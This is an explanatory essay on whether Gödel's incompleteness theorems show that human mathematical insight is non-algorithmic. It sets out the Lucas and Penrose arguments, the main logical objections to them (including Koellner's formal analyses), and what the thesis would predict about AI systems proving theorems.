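# What AI progress in mathematical proof says about claims of non-algorithmic human insight

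## What does it mean to say that mathematical insight is not algorithmic?

The non-computability thesis holds that human mathematical insight does something that no algorithm can do or fully simulate. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, so the thesis, if true, limits every computer program, present or future. Its defenders base it on the incompleteness theorems, two results in logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. AI systems are algorithms too, and they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. People on both sides of this old philosophical argument can check it against that record.

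The best-known form of the argument comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who wrote in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem seemed to prove "that minds cannot be explained as machines". The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two widely read books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and tied it to a theory of consciousness based on quantum physics. Most logicians reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* reports a "wide consensus" that such arguments fail, mainly because they need people to be able to tell whether any given set of axioms is free of contradiction. Critics give different reasons for rejecting the argument, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sorts their objections into several families and records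 replies to many of them.

### Algorithms and the halting problem

The sieve of Eratosthenes is a simple algorithm for finding primes. To find the primes up to 100, you list the numbers from 2 to 100, go through them in order, and cross out all larger multiples of each number not already crossed out. The numbers left are the primes. A person can follow these steps without knowing what a prime is. Something is "computable" if a procedure of this kind can produce it.

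Proving that algorithms cannot do something requires a stricter definition of an algorithm, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the rules determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of a machine with two states. In the first state, it writes 0, moves right and switches to the second. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and switches back, so it prints 0101... forever.

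Turing gave his machine an endless tape and unlimited time, so anything it cannot compute is also beyond any ordinary computer that anyone could build. Some functions count as computable even though computing them would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute everything that is computable in the everyday sense. Nobody can strictly prove it, because the everyday sense is informal, but the rival definitions of the 1930s all turned out to be equivalent to Turing's and no counterexample has appeared. A Turing machine could also run a neural network, though extremely slowly, because running one consists of arithmetic on stored numbers.

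The sieve stops when it reaches the end of its list, while the 0101 machine never stops. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether the program will ever stop. No such algorithm exists. Suppose there were such an algorithm, called H. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when it runs on its own text. D loops forever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P runs forever. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is correct for every program.

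The undecidability of the halting problem means that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops. It does not identify any particular program whose behavior machines can never determine. For any one program, the correct answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so one of two trivial algorithms prints it, and the difficulty is in knowing which one.

### Never-halts statements and the Riemann hypothesis

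If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it for long enough. If it never halts, running it will never show that, so an argument is needed. A never-halts statement is a claim that a particular program runs forever (logicians call the equivalent arithmetical statements Π1). Many famous problems have this form, although their usual wording doesn't mention a program.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, and a mathematician working with an AI system proved it in November 2026. Riemann's version concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, but an equivalent version concerns primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss had estimated the number of primes up to x by assuming that about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding up. In the 'primes' version of the hypothesis, the error in this estimate never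 exceeds a fixed multiple of √x·ln x, which is tiny compared with the number of primes. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and under the explicit bound in Rosebrock (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers*, the estimate is off by fewer than 92,000.

It is not obvious how to turn this into a question about a program that runs forever. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, found a version that makes it easy. Write H_n for the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

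sum of the divisors of n ≤ H_n + exp(H_n)·ln(H_n),

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. At n = 1 both sides equal 1.

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H_12 is about 3.1032, exp(H_12) is about 22.269 and ln(H_12) is about 1.1324. Multiplying the last two gives about 25.22, and adding H_12 gives a bound of about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds for 12.

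Divisor sums are connected to primes through numbers like 12, whose divisor sums are unusually large for their size. The most extreme of these numbers are products of all the primes up to some point, with the smallest primes repeated. If the count of primes somewhere exceeded Gauss's estimate by too much, numbers built from those primes would have divisor sums above the bound. Lagarias used earlier work by Guy Robin to make this exact. If the hypothesis is true, the inequality follows for every n from 5041 upwards, and a computer check covers the first 5040 cases. If the hypothesis is false, the inequality fails for infinitely many n.

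A program could take n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute both sides, and stop as soon as it finds a divisor sum larger than the bound. (Because the bound is hardly ever a whole number, the program would have to return to earlier values of n with more and more decimal places, and stop only when the excess is larger than any possible rounding error.) If the Riemann hypothesis is false, some n breaks the inequality, and the program eventually finds it and stops. Otherwise, it runs forever. The statement "this program never halts" is therefore equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Running the program is not a promising way to settle the question, since Lagarias pointed out that any counterexample would have to be very large.

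### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

Showing that a program never halts requires a proof, and logicians have defined proof as exactly as Turing defined algorithm, using formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual system of set theory, is much stronger and is enough for practically all ordinary mathematics.

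A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. One that proved both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime" would be inconsistent, and in classical logic it would then prove every statement in its language. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. One with the axiom "every odd number is prime" is unsound, because it proves that 9 is prime. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound.

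Every consistent formal system that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that there is some statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with a refinement that J. Barkley Rosser added in 1936. Gödel showed how to construct an example. Given a description of a system F, one can mechanically write down an arithmetical sentence, called the Gödel sentence of F, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of it. If F did prove this sentence, the proof would be a finite string of symbols, and F has enough arithmetic to verify that such a string exists. F would then also prove that the sentence is false, making F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of its Gödel sentence, and the sentence is therefore true.

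The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind (with slightly more arithmetic) cannot prove its own consistency. Both theorems require consistency because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence and the statement that it is consistent.

The consistency of F is a never-halts statement. A program can list F's proofs and stop if it finds a contradiction, and F is consistent exactly when that program runs forever. The Gödel sentence is also a never-halts statement, about a program that searches for a proof of that sentence. The halting problem gives a short proof of a version of Gödel's result. Suppose some sound formal system proved every true never-halts statement. Then we could find out whether any program halts by alternating between running it and listing the system's proofs. Eventually, either the program would stop or a proof that it never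 stops would appear. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So every sound formal system fails to prove some true never-halts statements.

Gödel's theorems concern proof within one system at a time, and do not show, as people often think, that some truths can never be proved by anyone. Anyone who trusts F can add its Gödel sentence as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that sentence in one line, but has a Gödel sentence of its own. If F is consistent, adding the negation instead gives a system that is consistent but unsound. Mathematicians also step outside particular systems in ordinary work. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, always come down to zero, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Incompleteness does not affect every part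 of mathematics. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement in the standard formal version of Euclidean geometry.

### What the thesis adds

These results are settled mathematics and don't describe people. The non-computability thesis adds a claim about what happens when a mathematician sees that something is true. Penrose (1990), in a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, argued that the laws of physics leave room for an action that is "not algorithmic", meaning that no computer can properly simulate it. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, a review of Penrose's second book, stated Penrose's conclusion more bluntly: "human thought is uncomputable".

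The thesis is that a computer cannot fully simulate a mathematician, even in the sense that a weather program simulates a storm without producing rain. A simulation in this sense would only have to print the theorems that the mathematician would have reached. The thesis is therefore stronger than the claim that mathematicians do not feel as if they are following rules. People do not feel themselves following rules when they recognise a face either, but that does not show that there are no rules.

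It also separates the thesis from the view that machines lack consciousness. A philosopher could reject the thesis, granting that a computer might one day produce every proof a human could, and still deny that the computer would be conscious. A machine might also have experiences of some kind and still fall short of human mathematicians. Penrose does connect the two subjects, arguing from the limits of algorithms to claims about the physics of consciousness, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics doubt that the claims about physics follow from those limits.

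The thesis applies to machines of any speed, so the limits of present hardware are not evidence for it. If present computers are too slow to find a certain proof, a faster one may find it next year, and a Turing machine, which has unlimited time and tape, can find it in principle. Lucas expected machines to outdo human minds at many particular tasks, but he claimed that any one machine, however fast, would be unable to do something that a mind can do.

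## How do the arguments from Gödel's theorem run, and where are they disputed?

Lucas and Penrose each describe a way to find, for any machine that proves theorems, a truth that the machine cannot prove but a person can recognise. Penrose's version uses the halting problem and is easier to follow because it requires almost no formal logic.

### Penrose's argument from halting

Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write C_q(n) for program number q running on the number n. Suppose a procedure, A, combines every method mathematicians have for showing that programs never halt. Given two numbers, q and n, A stops only when it has established that C_q(n) never halts. The argument assumes that A is sound, so whenever A(q,n) stops, C_q(n) never halts.

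1. Give A the same number twice. A(n,n) depends on one number only, so it is an ordinary program with a place in the numbered list. Call that place k. For every n, A(n,n) and C_k(n) are then the same computation.
2. Set n equal to k. Now A(k,k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
3. Suppose this computation stops. Then A(k,k) has stopped, and because A is sound, C_k(k) runs forever. The same computation cannot both stop and run forever, so it never stops.
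4. The statement "C_k(k) never halts" is therefore true. A could establish it only by stopping on the pair (k,k), which it never does.

Suppose, for example, that A is a loop detector. It simulates C_q(n), records the complete state of the simulated machine after each step, and stops if a state recurs. (If the simulated program halts, the detector is designed to run forever.) This is sound, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state will repeat the same loop forever. When the detector is run on its own computation, the simulated detector's record keeps growing, so no state ever repeats and the detector never stops. A person who understands why the detector is reliable can work out that it never stops, but the detector never reports this.

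Nobody disputes the derivation as mathematics, but there is disagreement about the word "knowably" in the conclusion Penrose drew from it. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a logician's review of *Shadows of the Mind*, described the derivation as a variant of Turing's own proof about the halting problem. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not establish truths by means of any "knowably sound algorithm". If they knew that A was sound, they would know that C_k(k) never halts, and A cannot establish that. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, a computer scientist's review of the same book, accepted this conclusion too but thought it harmless to AI. Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentators on the book, remarked that none of them had challenged it.

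### Lucas's argument from the Gödel sentence

Any machine that prints theorems corresponds to a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas claimed that a mind can see that this sentence is true by following Gödel's reasoning from outside the system. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If my mind is equivalent to a Turing machine, then the collection of all the mathematical sentences I accept, along with everything that follows from them, is the output of a formal system, so it leaves out a true Gödel sentence. But I can see that this sentence is true, so I accept it, and it belongs to the collection after all.

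The two versions are closely related. If A works by searching through the proofs of a system F, then "C_k(k) never halts", like a Gödel sentence for F, is true exactly when F has no proof of it.

Lucas presented his version as a contest. A mechanist, someone who holds that a machine could match the mathematical mind, proposes a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine as an axiom, Lucas answers with the Gödel sentence of the new machine. He claimed that the mind can beat any machine the mechanist proposes, not that a single sentence defeats them all.

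### Can we see that the sentence is true?

Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Responding in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that a machine can prove this conditional too. Feferman notes that Peano arithmetic is enough to prove it for any such system. The person therefore has no advantage over the machine unless they can also establish that F is consistent.

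People can see that some systems are consistent. Most mathematicians are as sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent as they are of anything. But Lucas's argument requires people to be able to see this for every consistent system a mechanist might propose, and hard cases are simple to construct. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, added the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can verify a counterexample, and the system contradicts itself. When Koellner wrote, nobody could see whether this system was consistent, because that would have meant settling the Riemann hypothesis.

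Any other never-halts statement can replace the Riemann hypothesis here, so a mind that could judge the consistency of every formal system could decide every never-halts statement, which no algorithm can do. Koellner objects that an argument against mechanism cannot start by assuming such a power, because the assumption already contains the conclusion. Stern reports in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf and the logician Per Lindström also doubted that even an idealised mind could judge every system's consistency.

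Lucas replied that the mechanist is offering the machine as a model of a mind and must therefore vouch for its consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything and would be a poor model. Lucas can then rely on that assurance to conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. But the machine could use the same assurance. If someone adds "F is consistent" to F as an axiom, the enlarged system proves F's Gödel sentence in a few lines. Chalmers points out more generally that outside information does not help Lucas or Penrose. A contradiction arises only if F can establish its own consistency using only its own resources.

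In *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) defends the step from "A is sound" to "we can see that A is sound" by appealing to trust. He argues that anyone who trusts a procedure to establish that certain computations never halt must also trust that its underlying system is consistent, which is a truth the procedure cannot establish. He calls the conclusions that mathematicians reach by careful proof "unassailable", and he thinks it unreasonable to accept them while doubting the methods that produced them.

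Penrose needs to assume only that F is consistent here. Suppose F proves that a program never halts, but the program halts after a million steps. F has enough arithmetic to verify those steps, so it also proves that the program halts, which makes F inconsistent. Therefore, if a consistent system with enough arithmetic proves that a program never halts, the program never halts. Feferman criticised *Shadows of the Mind* for confusing consistency with a stronger condition, omega-consistency. Penrose conceded the mistake, and both agreed that correcting it does not affect the argument.

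The appeal to trust is convincing for methods that mathematicians knowingly use. Someone who relies on Peano arithmetic to prove theorems can hardly claim to have no idea whether it is consistent. The appeal is much less convincing for an unexamined program running in someone's brain. I can depend on such a program every day without ever forming a belief about it, and if someone showed me the code, I might not know whether it was sound.

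Feferman also questions where mathematicians' trust in a formal system comes from. Penrose thinks they recognise that a system is sound by grasping what its axioms are about. Logicians can instead prove that the system is consistent if a second one is, and then find better reasons for believing in the second. Gödel said in a 1933 lecture that reading the axioms of set theory as meaningful statements presupposes a form of Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Feferman himself considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

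### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, which Koellner analyses in detail, he distinguished "objective" mathematics, meaning all mathematical truths, from "subjective" mathematics, meaning everything humans could in principle prove. No sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics, but Gödel left open whether some system produces exactly what humans can prove. He said that nobody can consistently claim both to perceive with mathematical certainty that a system is correct and to believe that it contains all the mathematics humans can prove. If such a system exists, then, humans could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct.

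From this he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" Diophantine problems (problems about whole-number solutions to equations), or both. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements that idealised humans can prove, and that these humans can prove only truths. Then F is sound, so it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, which is true. It cannot prove the negation either, because the negation is false. The idealised humans therefore cannot settle that sentence either.

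Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either claim. Lucas and Penrose thought they could prove the first. The logician George Boolos, whose comments Feferman quotes, warned that it is not obvious what it means to say that someone's mind "is" a Turing machine. A machine might represent a mind in many ways.

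Mechanists can comfortably accept the side of the disjunction on which there are true statements of arithmetic that neither people nor their machine equivalents could ever prove. Penrose finds this hard to believe. He recalled that, as a graduate student in the early 1950s, he had worried that some mathematical truths might be inaccessible to human reason, and he was "enormously gratified" to learn that Gödel's theorem did not imply this.

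### First way out: human mathematics is unsound

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound. Even if he is right, a mechanist can still say that mathematicians use an unsound algorithm, a sound one that they cannot know to be sound, or one too complex for anyone to identify.

Turing questioned the assumption of soundness before Lucas or Penrose wrote about the theorems. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent, but do not limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all machines at once.

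A very simple program shows how much allowing mistakes matters. Given any program P, it immediately answers "P never halts". It then runs P, and changes its answer if P stops. Its final answer is correct for every P, which no algorithm limited to a single answer can achieve. However, there is no general way to tell whether its current answer is final. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both studied procedures of this kind in 1965. This program proves nothing, so it is not a model of a mathematician, but it shows that Turing's theorem does not rule out a self-correcting machine whose final answers about halting are all correct.

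Mathematicians make mistakes. McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before anyone exposed its error. McDermott also objects to treating a computer's outputs as the theorems of a consistent system. Unlike an inconsistent formal system, a computer that contradicts itself on one subject can still give sensible answers about everything else, as people do.

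Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors. He says he is concerned with the ideals against which they measure their work, not with their "often erroneous gropings". He points out that Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem supplied an important ingredient of the successful one by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken in 1976. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its foundations, most of science would fall with it.

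This reply shifts the argument from actual mathematicians to an ideal they approach. Penrose admits it may seem reasonable that the ideal is beyond computation while the mathematicians themselves are computational, but he objects that it would then be mysterious how they get closer to the ideal. A mechanist can explain this in ordinary terms. Mathematicians remove errors by checking each other's proofs, trying examples and discarding results that lead to contradictions, and machines can do each of these things without access to the complete set of mathematical truths.

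Penrose also tried to keep mathematicians' mistakes from affecting the argument. In *Shadows of the Mind* he imagined robot mathematicians that star any assertion they regard as unassailable. If mistakes among the starred assertions are rare and random, one could simulate every possible version of the robot in every possible environment and accept only the assertions that the great majority starred. McDermott answers that mathematicians depend on teachers, colleagues and changing interests, so the simulation would have to include whole societies, and ultimately copies of the universe. There would be little reason to regard the result as a sound procedure for proving theorems.

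Chalmers did not want to defend AI by arguing that human reasoning is unsound. He was inclined to agree with Penrose that people have a sound underlying competence, even if they sometimes make mistakes in practice. He also thought that a mechanist who relied only on human error would concede too much, because it would follow that no sound system could duplicate certain parts of human arithmetic. People would have to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, which he found implausible.

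### Second way out: sound, but not knowably sound

Gödel left open the possibility that some algorithm might produce exactly those statements of the form "this computation never halts" that humans can in principle establish, while humans remain unable to establish that the algorithm is sound. Penrose concedes that this is logically possible but argues that it is far-fetched, mostly because of how the algorithm would have had to originate.

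Penrose's main example is Goodstein's theorem, which cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic. He argues that people can readily see that it is true, so an algorithm behind human mathematics would have to go well beyond Peano arithmetic. Natural selection would somehow have had to put this algorithm in the brains of our ancestors, who would not have benefited from such sophistication. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to require consciousness and to be non-computational.

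Evolution did not select people for their ability to prove Goodstein's theorem. Penrose attributes that ability to a more general capacity that evolution did select for, and a mechanist can give the same explanation while holding that the capacity is computational. An ability to learn, use language, form abstractions and notice patterns would have been useful to our ancestors, and thousands of years of shared mathematics could then have taken it much further. Penrose needs a reason to think that no algorithm could have such a general ability, and natural selection does not provide one. At this point the argument is about what is probable and no longer relies on Gödel's theorem.

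### Third way out: too complex to identify

Even if people could recognise that a neatly written set of axioms is sound, an algorithm for a human mind might look nothing like that. Chalmers suggests thinking of it as a simulation of an entire brain, which takes a statement as input and eventually outputs yes or no. A theorem of the logician William Craig guarantees that an equivalent system of axioms and rules exists, but the rules might be about as complicated as the simulation. Penrose had argued that we could check the soundness of our own system one rule at a time, since we would hardly rely on rules that we found dubious, but nobody could check rules this complicated.

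Penrose replies that size does not matter in principle. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes deals with numbers too large to write down in the observable universe, and mathematicians still accept it. But Euclid had a short argument that covers all of those numbers, so he did not have to inspect each one. To show similarly that a vast, untidy program is sound, we would need a general reason why everything it outputs is true, and there may not be one that humans can find.

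Penrose's better reply is to look at how the algorithm was made. Engineers might not understand the finished mind of a robot mathematician, but they would know the procedures that produced it, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and a simulated environment. In principle, those procedures determine everything the robot would ever assert as unassailable, and this output defines a formal system. The robot could read about its own construction and work out which formal system it was supposed to be.

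That addresses identification but not soundness. McDermott wrote that if someone showed him a program and said it embodied him, he would have "no reason at all" to believe its conclusions were always correct. Penrose thought he could overcome this objection too, with an argument in which the reasoner does not have to examine the program.

### "Suppose I am F"

In his second argument, Penrose assumes that a particular formal system captures human reasoning and derives a contradiction from the assumption itself. The argument appears deep in *Shadows of the Mind*, and he complained in 1996 that only one of his nine commentators, Chalmers, had discussed it in detail. "I am F" is short for the claim that the system F contains exactly the methods of proof that humans can in principle use. The argument runs roughly as follows.

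1. Suppose that I am F. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be the system F with the extra axiom "I am F". On the present supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. I have now established the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". I established it by my own reasoning, so if I am F, then F proves it.
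5. F′ contains everything in F, together with the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 3.
6. So I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

I infer that F is sound from the supposition that F is me, without having to examine F and judge whether its axioms are true. This avoids the consistency objection to Lucas and would work even if F were enormously complicated. Chalmers thought this argument much more challenging than the earlier ones and said that no knockdown refutation was obvious.

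Chalmers eventually located a problem in the assumption that I know myself to be sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without any reference to machines. Take any reasoner, computational or not, who can do basic arithmetic. Suppose that whenever the reasoner can assert something, they can also assert that they believe it. Suppose also that they know this about themselves, and know they can draw simple logical inferences. Gödel's technique yields a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G".

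The reasoner can now think, "If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not, since that is what G says, so my beliefs would be contradictory. But I know that my beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe G. That is what G says, so G is true." The reasoner now believes G, so by the first steps of this argument their beliefs are contradictory.

Penrose derives a contradiction from two assumptions, that I am the formal system F and that I know I am sound, and rejects the first. Chalmers's version reaches a contradiction without assuming that I am F, so it is natural to reject the assumption that I know I am sound. People may be sound, but on this analysis they cannot be unassailably certain of it.

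McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Scientists connect a person's brain to two lights, marked "yes" and "no", which flash according to the answer the person believes. They ask, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person believes it will not, it flashes, and they are wrong. If they believe it will, the "yes" light flashes instead, and they are wrong again. Someone whose beliefs are always right must therefore have no belief about the answer, so neither light flashes. An onlooker can see that the correct answer is then "no", but if the person reasons, "I am always right, so the 'no' light will not flash", the "no" light flashes and they are wrong. This would happen however clever the person was, and whether or not their brain was a computer.

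McCullough also showed that going beyond computation does not escape Gödel's theorem. If we add every true statement of arithmetic to the axioms of set theory, no algorithm can list the resulting axioms, yet the theory still has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove, and it cannot prove its own consistency. If Penrose's reasoning worked, it would therefore count against any mathematical theory of the mind, including the new physics he hopes for. Penrose later acknowledged part of this. He considered modelling the mind as a Turing machine with an "oracle", an imaginary device that correctly answers questions no algorithm can, and observed that Gödel's method lets us go beyond such machines too. He took this to mean that whatever the mind does must be very subtle, but it could equally mean that the method goes wrong when people apply it to themselves.

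### Penrose's restriction and the formal analyses

Penrose answered that self-trust causes paradoxes only when a reasoner may make assertions about anything. He imagined a reasoner who asserts every true never-halts statement and nothing else. Such a reasoner can privately believe in their own soundness without contradiction. The troublesome sentence G is about belief, so it is not a never-halts statement and the reasoner may not assert it.

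The example is consistent, but the "I am F" argument does not keep to the restriction. In step 4, F has to prove the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′) is true". Only the second half of this is a never-halts statement. The first half is a claim about what humans can prove, which puts the conditional outside the permitted class. Stern makes this objection to any version that restricts the principles to arithmetical sentences. Without the restriction, Penrose needs to assume that whatever humans can prove is true, and that humans can prove whatever he has established in the argument. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these two principles are inconsistent if they apply to all sentences. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, like Chalmers, had already pointed out this conflict in Penrose's assumptions. Inconsistent assumptions imply every statement, so deriving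 a conclusion from them does not show that the mind is not a machine.

There are several ways to restrict or replace the principles, and one of them might have rescued the argument. Koellner investigated this by writing down explicit axioms and working out what follows. His first paper uses a system called EAT, which combines Peano arithmetic with axioms for truth and for what an idealised human mind can prove. The axioms are generous to Lucas and Penrose. They assume that the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those too long for any real person to read, never proves anything false, and knows what it can prove.

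Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. By considering three versions of mechanism, the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed that EAT does not prove the stronger claim that no machine matches the mind.

| Claim about the idealised mind | Is it consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
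| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to be its match | No (Reinhardt) |

A mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which machine, just as people know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose went wrong on this point. Their reasoning supports the conclusion that we cannot know of any particular machine that it is our equal, but it does not follow that no machine is our equal.

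EAT cannot express the "I am F" argument, which needs a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore turned to a stronger system, DTK. DTK also proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it, and it can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Strengthening the axioms about what humans can prove does not change this. Gödel had hoped that a satisfactory treatment of the paradoxes about truth and provability would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine, but Koellner found reasons to doubt that any plausible change to the theory of truth would provide one.

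*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* disputes Koellner's verdict on two steps, defending them as legitimate if the formulas concern only arithmetic, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. A follow-up, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, concludes that under certain conditions the set of mathematical statements that humans can know must differ from the output of every formal system. That would be a remarkable result if the conditions held for real people, but it would not by itself establish that people can prove more than machines, because the sets could also differ if the human one left out statements that a system produces.

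## Which abilities do the arguments say machines will lack?

An argument can fail and still have a true conclusion. Machines might turn out to lack mathematical insight even if Lucas and Penrose never proved that they must, so it is worth working out what their conclusion predicts. Penrose gives more to work with, because he wrote at length about what machines would be unable to do. In *Shadows of the Mind* he distinguishes four positions on computers and consciousness:

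- A: Thinking is computation, and a computer running the right program would be conscious.
- B: A computer could simulate everything the brain does, but the simulation would not be conscious.
- C: Consciousness comes from the brain's physical action, and no computer can properly simulate that action.
- D: Science cannot explain consciousness in physical, computational or any other terms.

Penrose holds C. According to a summary of the book in the Gifford Archives, he thinks that science can account for consciousness but does not yet have the tools. The philosopher John Searle holds B. He wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that simulating a mental state does not produce one, just as simulating an explosion does not produce an explosion. He added that Penrose goes further and denies that a computer can simulate the mind.

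### Why position C predicts a difference in behaviour

If B is true, no examination could distinguish the machine from a mathematician. A computer that simulated every physical event in a mathematician's brain would also simulate the signals going to the hand, so it would write the same proofs.

Position C removes that guarantee, but it does not by itself imply that a machine would behave differently. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, a philosopher's review of the book, Maudlin (1995) imagines a super-mathematician who finds out whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking all of the infinitely many numbers one by one. No Turing machine can do that, but one can still print the right answer, "yes", because there is an ordinary finite proof. Likewise, a brain might do something that no computer can simulate and still give only answers that a computer could give.

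This version of C is too weak for Penrose, because his main evidence for C is the argument from Gödel's theorem, which is about truths that people can establish and machines cannot. If machines could match everything that mathematicians say and write, the argument would give no reason to think that the physics of the brain is beyond computation. Maudlin found no argument in the book that gets from Gödel's theorem to physics without relying on outward behaviour.

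Penrose did predict a difference in behaviour. He wrote in *Shadows of the Mind* that a robot's lack of consciousness "ought ultimately to reveal itself, after a sufficiently long interrogation". In his 1990 summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he discussed the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that no algorithmic computer would properly pass it, "at least not in the foreseeable future". A reviewer of *Shadows of the Mind* in the London Review of Books dropped the qualification and read him as saying that computers will never pass.

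How much each argument rules out depends on whether it concerns what machines can do in principle, what they will do in practice, or what they understand.

### The strict reading

On the strict reading, the thesis is that no single algorithm matches everything that humans could in principle come to know. This version is the closest to Gödel's theorem. Penrose defended it in 1996, when he told his critics that he was mainly concerned with the computations that people can "in principle" perceive will never halt. Lucas's contest also fits this reading, since the human faces one machine at a time.

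On this reading, the thesis does not rule out any finite achievement. For any finite list of theorems, such as everything mathematicians will publish before 2100, some program prints that list, because a program can contain it. Maudlin made the same point about conversation. If Penrose could not follow a sentence that takes 100,000 years to say, then he could take part in only finitely many conversations, and an enormous table could hold his reply at every point in each of them. A computer that looked up his replies in the table would pass for Penrose without understanding anything.

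Penrose was tempted to answer the lookup-table objection with only "be reasonable!" He noted that a table could also reproduce astronomers' finite set of planetary observations, yet people still learn physics from them. He added that a table imitating a person would have to be exponentially larger than that person, and that whoever filled it with correct mathematical answers would already need understanding. These are good reasons not to treat the table as a model of a mathematician, but they don't identify a theorem that machines can never reach, and on the strict reading no such theorem exists.

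A less artificial example is a program that lists every proof in ZFC in order of length, without anyone supplying the answers. Given enough time, it will find a proof of every theorem that mathematicians have derived from those axioms. People had to choose the axioms, and Penrose could say that their insight went into the choice. But when someone proves an ordinary theorem from ZFC, the program would eventually prove it too, though the search might take too long to be practical.

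So no number of machine proofs can refute the strict reading, and no number of machine failures can confirm it.

### The practical reading

On the practical reading, machines will fall short on real problems that need insight. To get there from the strict reading, Penrose must also assume that working mathematicians use their non-computable ability when they choose an approach or recognise that an idea will succeed, and not only when logicians think about Gödel sentences.

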